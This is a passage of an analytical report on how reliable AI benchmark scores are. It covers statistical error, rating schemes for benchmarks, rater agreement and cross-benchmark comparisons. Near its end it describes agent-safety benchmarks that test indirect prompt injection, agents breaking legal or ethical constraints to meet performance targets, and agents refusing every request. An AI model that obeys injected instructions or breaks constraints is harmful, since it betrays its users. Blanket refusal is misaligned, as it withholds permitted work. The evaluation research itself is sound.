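The choice can also determine whether one model is ahead of another. In another of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true/false questions without randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions. But either total would typically change by about 5 on a fresh set of 100, so the lead is almost no evidence about performance on other questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but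 not in generalized accuracy.

The report's main technical proposal is to use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. Instead of only averaging the scores, the evaluator models the chance of each correct answer. In a simple version, if p is the probability that a model passes an item, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the item's difficulty

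and the item difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. Fitting this equation to all the answers gives an estimate of each model's ability, each item's difficulty and the spread of difficulties in the super-population.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different margins of error. The simple standard error, calculated from the spread of item results, was too large for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but averaging over more runs narrowed the interval, and the mixed model narrowed it further. The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, so it is only as trustworthy as those assumptions. NIST limits its claim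 to statistical models that are "well specified" and says the method offers some ways to check this.

GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the models, so a benchmark description that gives only those labels is a poor guide to how well the questions will distinguish between models.

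BIG-Bench Hard also contains a real but milder example of the difference between agents A and B. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on two of its tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, their results on each question were more consistent from run to run than on the logic task, but varied more from question to question. Within-item variance therefore depends on the kind of item as well as on the model, and neither effect is visible in the average.

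### Graders and scaffolds

The two-part formula has no separate term for the grader or for the scaffold around an agent. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for human testing, adds a variance term for each such condition and for its combinations with the others.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, graded by a panel of three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and a further 16.7% came from judges differing on particular items. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Adding judges would therefore have improved this score's reliability more than adding items. It would not have corrected a mistake that all the judges shared, and Messing treats whether judges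 are correct as a question of validity that needs outside evidence.

For agents, the scaffold can set a limit that no number of items removes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks. They measure how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models with a coefficient between 0 and 1. In simplified notation, for n tasks and m scaffolds:

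reliability = M / (M + T/n + F/m + R/(n × m))

M is the variance from differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, F is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. As n grows, T/n and R/(n × m) shrink towards zero, but F/m does not change.

Nine of the benchmarks ranked complete systems (a model with its scaffold) with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. They ranked models alone with a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. The gains are limited because adding tasks cannot average out an advantage that comes from the scaffold. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the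 estimates are rough, but this reason for the limit holds regardless.

If the models being compared become about equally good, M shrinks and the ranking becomes less reliable, even though the benchmark hasn't changed. Hardy and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a property of a claim and a test design, not of a benchmark alone, and recommend estimating it again when the competing models change.

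### Whether the items are a random sample

Generalized accuracy depends on Miller's assumption that the items are a random draw from a larger population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark developers choose items. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Many more picked items deliberately to cover a topic, or kept those that met set criteria.

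Convenient items can differ from the rest in ways that affect performance. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict performance on problems with large numbers, where language models do poorly.

Collecting more data does not remove this kind of bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this with a dataset in which people rated a chatbot's replies to them. The researchers deliberately sampled the replies that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less often than 95% of the time.

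Some benchmarks also use models to choose their items. MMLU-Pro, for example, dropped questions that too many models on a panel answered correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows how removing whole items can affect a comparison. If a share W of the intended population is missing, the true difference between two models is

(1 − W) × difference on the kept items + W × difference on the excluded items

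Suppose a filter removes half the items. A model that leads by 3 points on the kept half and trails by 5 on the removed half is behind by 1 point overall. The benchmark's results cannot show this, because nobody has run the models on the removed items. In practice, Li did not find a widespread change in rankings. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, the unusual changes in order were mainly among models scoring close to chance and models derived from Llama 2, whose model line supplied half of the panel's votes.

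A deeper objection is that the super-population may not exist. The abstract of the 2012 version of Berk and Freedman's *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2001) calls inference from convenience samples "a risky business". *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) reports their complaint that the definition of a super-population is circular: it is whatever population the data would have come from if they had been a random sample.

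The problems in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from only twelve projects and passed several filters. The population they most naturally represent is the set of problems that the same process would have produced from similar projects, which is much narrower than "software engineering".

The standard error is still useful despite this objection. If one model's lead would disappear on another sample of very similar items, there is little reason to expect it to hold in real work. For a benchmark with no sampling plan, the margin of error is best read as a minimum, because selection bias adds an unknown amount of error. A benchmark author who defines the population and samples from each part of it can make a stronger claim, and may get a smaller error than with simple random sampling.

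### The theory of capability behind a score

Even with a perfect random sample, it is unclear what the average measures. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who uses a score as evidence of ability assumes a theory of capability, which is an account of how ability produces right and wrong answers. Reporting the plain percentage also relies on such a theory, because it treats all items as equally informative.

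Item response theory assigns each item a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models, and infers the ability that best explains a model's pattern of answers. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore get different ability estimates. Skill-based theories instead assume that each item requires certain skills, such as addition and subtraction, and estimate which ones the model has mastered.

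Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same seven open models on eight tasks, after rewording the items to allow for sensitivity to phrasing. The percentages and the item response estimates mostly ranked the models in the same order. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task but had a lower estimated ability on the sarcasm task, because the sarcasm questions were easier. The two skill-based theories also gave mostly similar results, except on social reasoning. One had no separate skill for world knowledge, so failures on a film recommendation task counted as poor social reasoning. In the other, which included world knowledge, those failures counted as gaps in knowledge instead, and social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

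They also identify a weakness in the random-sample assumption that more items would not fix. Choosing an item involves choosing a question and then a phrasing, but a benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers. If a model does badly with those writers' style, the effect is present in every item and can't be distinguished from low ability. Several rewordings of each question help to separate the two, although the evaluator still has to assume that the rewordings resemble the ways people would naturally ask.

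There are two main objections to the argument. Some engineers use benchmarks only as quick signals during development and do not need a theory of ability. Others care only whether a score predicts outcomes after deployment. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but reply that people later cite the same scores as evidence of scientific progress, and the assumptions matter for that use. Their results suggest that the most worrying claims are those that a model lacks a particular skill, because they can depend on which skills the evaluator chose to include. A rough ranking may stay the same under a different theory.

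### Which characteristics enter the formulas

The formulas include the number of items, n, and the number of runs, k, although k is part of the evaluation protocol rather than the benchmark. Item diversity can raise or lower the score's precision. Near-duplicates reduce the number of independent items, so avoiding them makes the score more precise. A wider range of topics can make it less precise by increasing the between-item variance, but the score then describes a wider population. A benchmark can therefore look more reliable simply because it covers fewer topics.

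Reliability also depends on item difficulty, because the variance of a pass/fail item is largest at a 50% pass rate and zero at 0% and 100%. The numbers of judges and scaffolds matter only in the extended versions.

The formulas have no term for who wrote the items, whether the answer key is correct or whether the answers are public. All of these can change a model's pass probabilities, which are inputs to the formulas. Suppose agent B has memorised the answers to 100 of the 200 items and still passes each of the rest with probability 0.7. Its score rises from 70% to 85%, and its standard error on the fixed benchmark after five runs falls from 1.4 points to 1.0. The contaminated score is more repeatable, but it overstates the agent's pass rate on items it hasn't memorised by 15 points.

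Evaluators also have to estimate the variances from data. If they know only the number of items, they can calculate only a worst case, which for independent pass/fail items is a standard error of 0.5 / √n, or about 3.5 percentage points for 200 items. To separate between-item variance from within-item variance, they need to run at least some of the items more than once. To estimate the effect of judges or scaffolds, they need more than one of each. To find out whether the score predicts anything outside the benchmark, they need results from outside it.

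## Studies in which raters score benchmarks against a list of features

Several research teams have read benchmarks' documentation and rated each benchmark against a list of features. Formulas for a score's uncertainty leave out many of these features. The ratings mostly concern benchmark reliability, though a few features concern score reliability. None of the ratings measures system reliability.

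### Eighteen facets and 23 instruments

*A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) presents a scheme for describing benchmarks, competitions, tests and datasets using 18 facets, each with two to four possible values. The researchers found no systematic scheme in AI research, so they adapted terms and structure from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, American guidelines for testing people. The work was part of an OECD project on AI and the future of skills, and there is also an OECD version of the scheme. The last column of the table shows how many of the 23 instruments were given the same value by all the raters.

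| Group | Facet | What the rater decides | All raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Purpose | Whether the aim is research, certification or something else | 22 |
| | Capability | Whether it measures performance on a task or an underlying capability | 9 |
| | Reference | Whether scores are absolute or relative, for example to human performance | 18 |
| | Coverage | Whether the items are a representative or biased sample | 13 |
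| | Specificity | Whether results depend only on the intended skill | 12 |
| | Realism | Toy problem, game, realistic setting or real life | 18 |
| Consistency | Judgeability | Automated, manual or mixed scoring | 22 |
| | Containedness | How far outside factors can affect the results | 22 |
| | Reproducibility | Exactly repeatable, partly random or not repeatable | 15 |
| | Reliability | Whether there are enough items or repetitions for low variance | 16 |
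| | Variation | Fixed, altered or newly generated items | 15 |
| | Adjustability | Whether evaluators can analyse or select items by features such as difficulty | 11 |
| Fairness | Antecedents | Made for AI or adapted from a human test | 19 |
| | Ambition | Short-term or long-term goal | 11 |
| | Partiality | Whether it favours particular technologies, conditions or cultures | 16 |
| | Objectivity | One specification for everyone, a customised one or a loose one | 22 |
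| | Progression | Ability at one moment or development during the test | 22 |
| | Autonomy | Independent system, system working with others, or component | 20 |

The scheme calls a test "contaminated" if it is meant to measure one skill but also depends on others, a meaning unrelated to training data. It has no facet for leaked test items or errors in the answer key. A rater could therefore fill in all 18 facets for SWE-bench Verified without recording the leaks and faulty graders that OpenAI later reported.

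The four raters were students in AI-related subjects and co-authors of the paper. Two senior researchers chose the instruments, which range from the image collection ImageNet to robot football. All four raters began with two instruments that the senior researchers had used to develop the facets, and received feedback on their answers. They then rated 11 more independently, and pairs of raters rated the last ten. The researchers clarified the rubric between batches, and raters had to revisit their earlier ratings. At the end, the raters compared their answers and changed a few.

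Nearly all 23 instruments served research, reported absolute scores, used fixed items and gave every participant the same specification. They split roughly in half on whether they measured a task or a capability, and also on specificity. About a quarter of the coverage ratings were "biased". Most instruments that aimed to measure a capability, especially the language tests, also depended on other skills. Cohn and colleagues suggest that this is because it is hard to isolate one ability when every question requires reading.

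ImageNet was the only instrument that at least half the raters considered partial, and one of two whose coverage every rater called biased. Cohn and colleagues think people may discover some kinds of partiality only after using a benchmark for a long time. If so, a rater could give a new benchmark a better rating than an old one with the same faults.

The raters judged nearly every instrument reliable, meaning it had enough items or repetitions to give similar results a second time. This facet is the closest to score reliability, but the raters judged it from documentation. They could instead have calculated a standard error from the item results and a few repeated runs.

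Later schemes include a six-axis taxonomy of agent safety benchmarks, but the more consequential change was from describing benchmarks to grading them.

### Points for good practice

*BetterBench*, by Reuel and colleagues, awards benchmarks points for 46 practices drawn from published research and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The practices cover four stages of a benchmark's life. Design includes defining the concept to be tested and involving experts in the field. Implementation includes sharing working code and a script that reproduces the first published results. Documentation covers limitations and statistical significance, and maintenance includes a way for users to report problems. The paper sets no criteria for a fifth stage, retirement, because the benchmarks under review are still active.

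A benchmark earns 15 points for each criterion it fully meets, 10 for each it partly meets, 5 if the developers only mention the issue, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues average the points within each stage and consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good. A clear licence and well-commented code can therefore make up for missing significance tests.

BetterBench scored 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models (general-purpose models such as large language models). The benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation. Most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make the results easy to replicate.

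The considerations left off the list matter as much for reliability as those on it. Reuel and colleagues kept only criteria that benchmark developers control, that the authors and interviewees agreed on and that outsiders can assess. They discuss several others but do not score them, because they depend on context or are hard to verify. These include whether a benchmark can detect a 1% improvement and whether model developers can raise their scores without improving the ability it tests. Both bear more directly on whether a result can be trusted than a licence does. Leaving them out is reasonable for a rating that has to be fair to every benchmark, but it biases the rating towards features that are easy to see.

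McGregor and colleagues included 19 of the practices from *BetterBench* in BenchRisk, their own rating system, which they published in October 2025. Reuel has moved on from *BetterBench* to a project that uses software to collect documentation, partly because forms that people must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted.

BenchRisk starts from what can go wrong. McGregor and colleagues worked through 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes, or ways in which a benchmark could mislead its user, together with 196 mitigations, which are practices that make a failure less likely or less damaging. They then use a formula from risk management:

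risk = severity × likelihood

Experts rate the severity of each failure mode from 0 to 1, and the top band means the benchmark could immediately lose all its usefulness. Likelihood always starts at 1, as if every failure were certain. Each mitigation removes a share of the remaining severity or likelihood, so two mitigations that each halve the likelihood reduce it to 0.25. The benchmark earns points equal to the risk its mitigations remove.

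For example, one failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune a model to it. Its severity is 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, restricts on-demand evaluation, and the reviewers estimated that this makes the failure 70% less likely. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and gets no points.

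McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of their five dimensions and convert the totals to a scale on which 100 means the benchmark has mitigated all known risk. The table shows scores for five of the 26 benchmarks and the average for all 26. ARC-AGI-Private is the withheld part of a set of abstract puzzles, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
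|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |
| Average of all 26 | 12 | 46 | 40 | 54 | 48 |

The benchmarks score lowest by far on longevity. Apart from the two at the top of the table, none scored above 28, and six scored 0. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the goals of academic authors, who are under pressure to publish their data so that others can reproduce the work. *BetterBench* gives points for accessible evaluation data, while BenchRisk gives points for keeping test data away from developers. The two can therefore rate the same benchmark in opposite ways, and a researcher could reasonably prefer the first rating while a buyer prefers the second.

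Comprehensiveness scored low for a different reason, which is that 16 of the benchmarks had nothing to reduce the risk that their authors had defined the task too broadly to cover it properly. Consistency, the dimension closest to score reliability, has the highest average score. Benchmark authors can improve it just by including enough prompts.

AILuminate's first place may partly reflect how the list of failure modes was developed. The list began with problems that came up while people were building AILuminate and its predecessor, and some members of the BenchRisk team also helped to build the benchmark. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this history probably favours the benchmarks they scored first. AILuminate may still deserve its place, since it does restrict access and test its presentation on potential users. But the gap between two benchmarks depends on severity and mitigation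 values that are expert estimates.

The plan for future scores is more worrying because McGregor and colleagues want benchmark authors to score themselves, without requiring evidence. They argue that authors know details that outsiders cannot see, and that a statement in a research paper is no better as evidence than a direct assertion. That may be true of the paper, but for a company choosing an AI system, a self-score is a claim by a supplier who benefits from a high score.

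### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues (November 2025) reviewed far more benchmarks but did not grade them. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 conference articles for relevant words, which left 2,189. A language model reduced these to 522, and expert reviewers kept 445. Each article then went to a reviewer, who used a codebook to record how well it supported each step of its argument, from phenomenon to task, metric and claim. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

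The table restates their main results as weaknesses. The last column shows how closely two coders agreed on each question in a sample of 46 articles, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Weakness | Share of articles | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of the phenomenon | 21.8% | 0.07 |
| Contested definition (among articles with one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
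| No random sampling of items | 82.9% | 0.12 |
| No statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 84.0% | Not given |
| No comparison with similar benchmarks | 64.8% | 0.22 |
| No human baseline | 67.6% | 0.61 |
| No evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 46.6% | 0.31 |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that someone needs. And 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, which can carry old faults into new tests and makes it more likely that models were trained on the items.

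Only the missing statistics directly concern score reliability. The other weaknesses mainly make it harder to tell what a score means, and some are not always faults. For example, a human baseline adds little if nobody intends to compare the model with people, and random sampling requires a population to draw from. Bean and colleagues accept that not every recommendation suits every benchmark, and ask authors to explain why they skip any. Their review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

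*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses software instead of raters. The software combines reported scores with descriptions that a language model extracts from benchmark papers and data pages. It then counts how many of 28 fields have an entry, including the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. Across 635 benchmarks, the median was three fields (10.7%).

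That median probably understates how well developers document their benchmarks, because it reflects gaps in what the software collected as well as gaps in the documentation. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the software's main source of benchmark information. The median benchmark was therefore almost certainly one without a description there, even if its developers had written a thorough paper. The field for whether a benchmark is still in use was empty for every benchmark because developers have to volunteer that information.

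Reuel, Chim and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the measurement. The temperature was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported a score. The developers supplied none of the basic settings, and the independent evaluators supplied 16.6% of them. These settings belong to the evaluation protocol, so even a perfectly documented benchmark would not supply them.

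*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) studied 522 prominent benchmarks, distinguishing between papers that only discuss a problem and benchmarks that test for it. The study covered six conditions of work inside organisations, such as needing someone's approval or relying on information that a colleague holds. For each condition, a language model read the benchmark's paper and judged whether the paper mentions the condition anywhere, whether it claims that the benchmark's own tasks, environment or grader include the condition, and whether it reports a result that measures the condition separately.

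Sixty per cent of the papers mentioned at least one of the six conditions, 23% claimed one and 16% measured one. One example of measurement is τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with the same lead author as this study. Its developers compared agents that acted alone with agents that had to guide a simulated user through the same kind of work. Success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini when they had to guide the user. If a benchmark tests agents only with such users and reports one overall score, nobody can tell whether an agent failed at the technical task or at guiding the user.

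The six conditions concern coverage and external validity, but the same three levels could be used to rate reliability features. For example, a paper might mention that models are sensitive to wording, include several wordings of each item, or report how much the score changes between them. Readers can learn how much wording matters only if the paper reports the change. *BetterBench* makes part of this distinction by giving fewer points for mentioning a practice than for following it. Counting mentions as coverage would have raised the number of benchmarks covering organisational conditions to almost four times the number that measured them.

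### How far raters agree

A rating is of little use if another rater would have given a different one. Raw agreement can be misleading because raters often agree by chance when almost every answer is the same. Cohn and colleagues report that all raters gave the same purpose for 22 of 23 instruments, but nearly all the instruments were for research. Two raters who each randomly wrote "research" 95% of the time would agree in about 90% of cases. Cohn and colleagues recognise this problem but report only counts, without correcting for chance.

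Raters agreed much less on the facets where the instruments differed. The last ten instruments had two raters each, who agreed on specificity for five instruments and on capability for four. If the raters had tossed coins, they would have agreed on about five. The first 13 instruments had four raters each, and all four agreed on specificity for seven, compared with the one or two expected from coin tosses. So the raters shared some understanding of specificity, although these 13 instruments included the two practice cases.

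The usual correction for chance agreement is a kappa statistic, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. McGregor and colleagues had five reviewers separately rate BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and obtained a kappa of 0.53, which is moderate agreement. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. The team tested agreement on only this benchmark, which it had already scored.

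For its other benchmarks, the BenchRisk team had two reviewers discuss each score until they agreed. Reuel and colleagues used a similar procedure for *BetterBench*, requiring at least two independent reviewers to reach a consensus. They never needed a third reviewer to settle a dispute, but their account of the method doesn't include how often the first two had disagreed. Discussion can remove careless errors, but it can't show that a different pair would have reached the same score.

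Bean and colleagues report agreement between coders in the most detail. Their average kappa was 0.52 across 30 questions, but agreement varied widely by question. Coders usually agreed on whether a benchmark was publicly available, but they agreed only 54% of the time on whether an article defined the phenomenon it measured. Two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78% of articles, the rate in the full review, would have agreed about 66% of the time. Because so few articles were coded twice, the true agreement may not have been worse than chance, but the finding that 21.8% of articles lack a definition still deserves little weight.

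High agreement scores in that study also need careful interpretation. Coders agreed 93% of the time on whether an article's claims matched its definition, which gave a kappa of 0.85. But they answered "yes" for about 96% of articles, and random answers at that rate would agree about 92% of the time. The kappa is high because Bean and colleagues chose a version that treats every possible answer as equally likely by chance. They had good reason to, since the more common versions can give misleading results when nearly all answers are the same. But with their version, a high kappa may show only that coders gave almost every article the same answer.

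The two newest studies provide less evidence of this kind. Barres and colleagues ran their language model again on 40 benchmarks, and the two runs agreed on 94% of the claim labels. The labels are therefore repeatable, but the model could have misread a definition the same way both times. Software also checked that every quotation supporting a label appeared in the paper, but this wouldn't catch a quotation the model had misunderstood. Reuel, Chim and colleagues report kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 for people who sorted recommendations from earlier research, but these don't apply to the completeness scores, which software produced.

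These results suggest that raters agree on facts they can look up, such as whether a human baseline exists. They agree much less on whether a test isolates the right skill or samples the right items, and these judgments matter more for whether the test's results can mislead. A difference of a few points between two benchmarks' scores could easily come from the choice of raters.

### Whether a high rating predicts anything

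Even if raters agreed perfectly, their ratings would still need to predict outcomes such as how long a benchmark stays useful or how many faulty items an audit finds. Of these teams, only McGregor and colleagues appear to have compared their ratings with what later happened to the benchmarks.

McGregor and colleagues looked at seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human baseline. For each, they compared the best score at release with the first score that beat the human baseline. Scores on ARC-AGI-Private, which has a high longevity rating, rose slowly between 2019 and mid-2024 compared with scores on the other benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues say the sample is far too small for a conclusion. The comparison also can't separate the effect of keeping a benchmark private from the effect of its difficulty. ARC's puzzles were unusually hard for the models of that period and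 might have lasted just as long if they had been public.

ARC also shows a limit of scoring benchmarks against any list. A score of 100 would mean only that a benchmark had dealt with every failure on the list. ARC's creators suspect that about 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions led developers to overfit, which means tuning their systems to the particular test. The list had a failure mode for unlimited runs but none for a large, limited number, so ARC's second-best longevity score could not reflect this problem. McGregor and colleagues have since proposed adding the missing failure mode.

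A weaker test is whether two ratings of benchmark quality agree. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BenchRisk and *BetterBench* scores. They explain that the two systems measure different things, since *BetterBench* does not assume that developers will try to exploit a test or that users will fail to read the documentation. This is plausible, but the study could also have missed a modest relationship because the samples are small. Even with all 26 benchmarks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level. Still, a buyer can't treat either score as a general measure of quality, because a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the other.

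Another informal check is to compare BenchRisk scores with known faults. Humanity's Last Exam has many faulty biology and chemistry answers, and it scores 41 for correctness, against an average of 46. The score is below average, as expected, but few readers would have inferred a problem this large from a five-point gap.

GSM8K seems to support ratings better. Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to it and noted that it had no held-out items for detecting contamination. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, so contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores. BenchRisk gives it only 5 for longevity. However, both teams rated GSM8K after these problems were well known, and a rater who knows how a benchmark failed can easily find the missing practice. Researchers could test ratings properly by recording them when benchmarks are released and checking the outcomes several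 years later.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues have some of the data for a quicker test, which would check whether well-documented benchmarks produce fewer conflicting scores. They found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. The analysis would have to allow for sampling error, which will push scores on small benchmarks past the 5% threshold more often. It would mainly test whether scores can be reproduced rather than whether they are right.

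Even a clear correlation would not prove that a practice works. Careful teams tend to do many things well, so benchmarks with human baselines might have fewer errors because the same teams also checked the answers. To find out whether a practice makes results more dependable, researchers have to change that practice and keep the rest of the benchmark the same.

A rating can usefully show that a practice is present. If a paper reports no uncertainty, a reader knows to calculate it before comparing two models. If the test data are public, an evaluator knows to check for contamination. However, the presence of a practice doesn't prove that it succeeded. A rater would have been right to credit SWE-bench Verified with expert review, but that review missed many of the flawed problems that OpenAI's audit later found.

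## Studies that compare results across many benchmarks

Ratings record what benchmark authors did. Researchers can find out whether those practices and features affect results by running a set of models on many benchmarks and comparing the scores. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, even if one is harder. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

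Some studies test whether benchmarks with the same label or design rank models similarly. Their results are mainly evidence about construct validity, and therefore about benchmark reliability. Others examine whether properties such as age or number of items correlate with an outcome such as saturation. Score reliability affects both kinds of study, because noisy scores produce unstable rankings. Neither kind measures system reliability, because they use average scores rather than a model's results on repeated attempts at the same task.

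### Six axes and four rankings

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely. It classifies each one along six axes that describe how the benchmark tests for danger rather than which danger it covers.

| Axis | What it describes | The 40 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | What pushes the agent towards unsafe behaviour | Its environment 13, other agents 9, incentives in the task 8, its own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
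| Environment fidelity | How realistic the setting is | Sandboxed 34, real tools in isolated containers 4, live systems 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
| Capability envelope | What the agent is able to do | Fixed tools 26, open-ended tools 7, planning with memory 6, text only 1 |
| Scoring | How the grader decides what is unsafe | Rules 28, language model 7, mixed 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
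| Granularity | What counts as a failure | A single action 16, a pattern over many scenarios 11, an outcome 10, a disposition 3 |
| Safety and utility | Whether useful work also counts | Safety only 24, separate scores 12, joint score 3, test for excessive refusals 1 |

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on the 24 safety-only benchmarks. Li and colleagues also found that none of the 40 benchmarks focuses mainly on robustness and reliability, although seven touch on them.

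They then compared twelve models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide hostile instructions in material the agent reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and records how often the agent breaks legal or ethical constraints to meet it. The samples were 50 cases per model for AgentHarm and InjecAgent, 250 for AgentDojo and about 80 for ODCV-Bench. The ODCV-Bench scores came from that benchmark's published results.

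The four rankings agreed little. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke constraints least often on ODCV-Bench, in 12% of runs, but attacks against it on AgentDojo had a 100% success rate. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. Among the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Statistical significance required a W of about 0.46, so the test could have missed weak agreement.

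Li and colleagues say that the taxonomy identifies which pairs of benchmarks are likely to disagree, but not by how much. Four benchmarks make six pairs, enough for a rough test of this claim. The next table shows how many axes separate each pair and how well the two rankings agree, as measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. The paper gives the τ values for ODCV-Bench with AgentDojo and with InjecAgent, and the other four are calculated from its rounded scores.

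| Pair | Axes on which they differ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and InjecAgent | 2 | −0.25 |
| AgentHarm and InjecAgent | 3 | 0.45 |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | 4 | −0.53 |
| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | 5 | −0.24 |
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 6 | 0.21 |
| InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench | 6 | 0.03 |

The results do not support the claim. Every pair differs on at least two axes and no pair agrees significantly, so the check includes no pair that should agree under the taxonomy. Any list of features on which these four benchmarks differ would have passed the same test. Agreement also doesn't fall as differences increase. The two pairs that differ on all six axes agree slightly better than the pair that differs on only two.

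Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranks them. This limits what can be learned from comparing it with AgentDojo, which should have been the most informative comparison because the two benchmarks are closest on the axes and test the same danger. Even the 0.45 correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent depends on a single model, Grok 4.20, which was the only one of the eleven models in that comparison to score above zero on InjecAgent. Its score came from one successful attack in 50.

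The AgentDojo results also need checking, because the scores may be reversed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues calculate attack success as one minus a security score. If that security score already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed and all three of its negative correlations would become positive. Li and colleagues interpret the 100% as real vulnerability in capable agents that follow every instruction they read, and point out that the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces. But a scoring mistake that applied to every workspace would look just as consistent, and the published scores are not enough to rule one out.

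The different rankings could all be correct, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. A buyer should therefore not treat any one of these scores as a general measure of agent safety.

### Benchmarks with the same label

A stronger test needs several benchmarks for each concept. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks under eleven concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, based on what each benchmark's authors said it measured.

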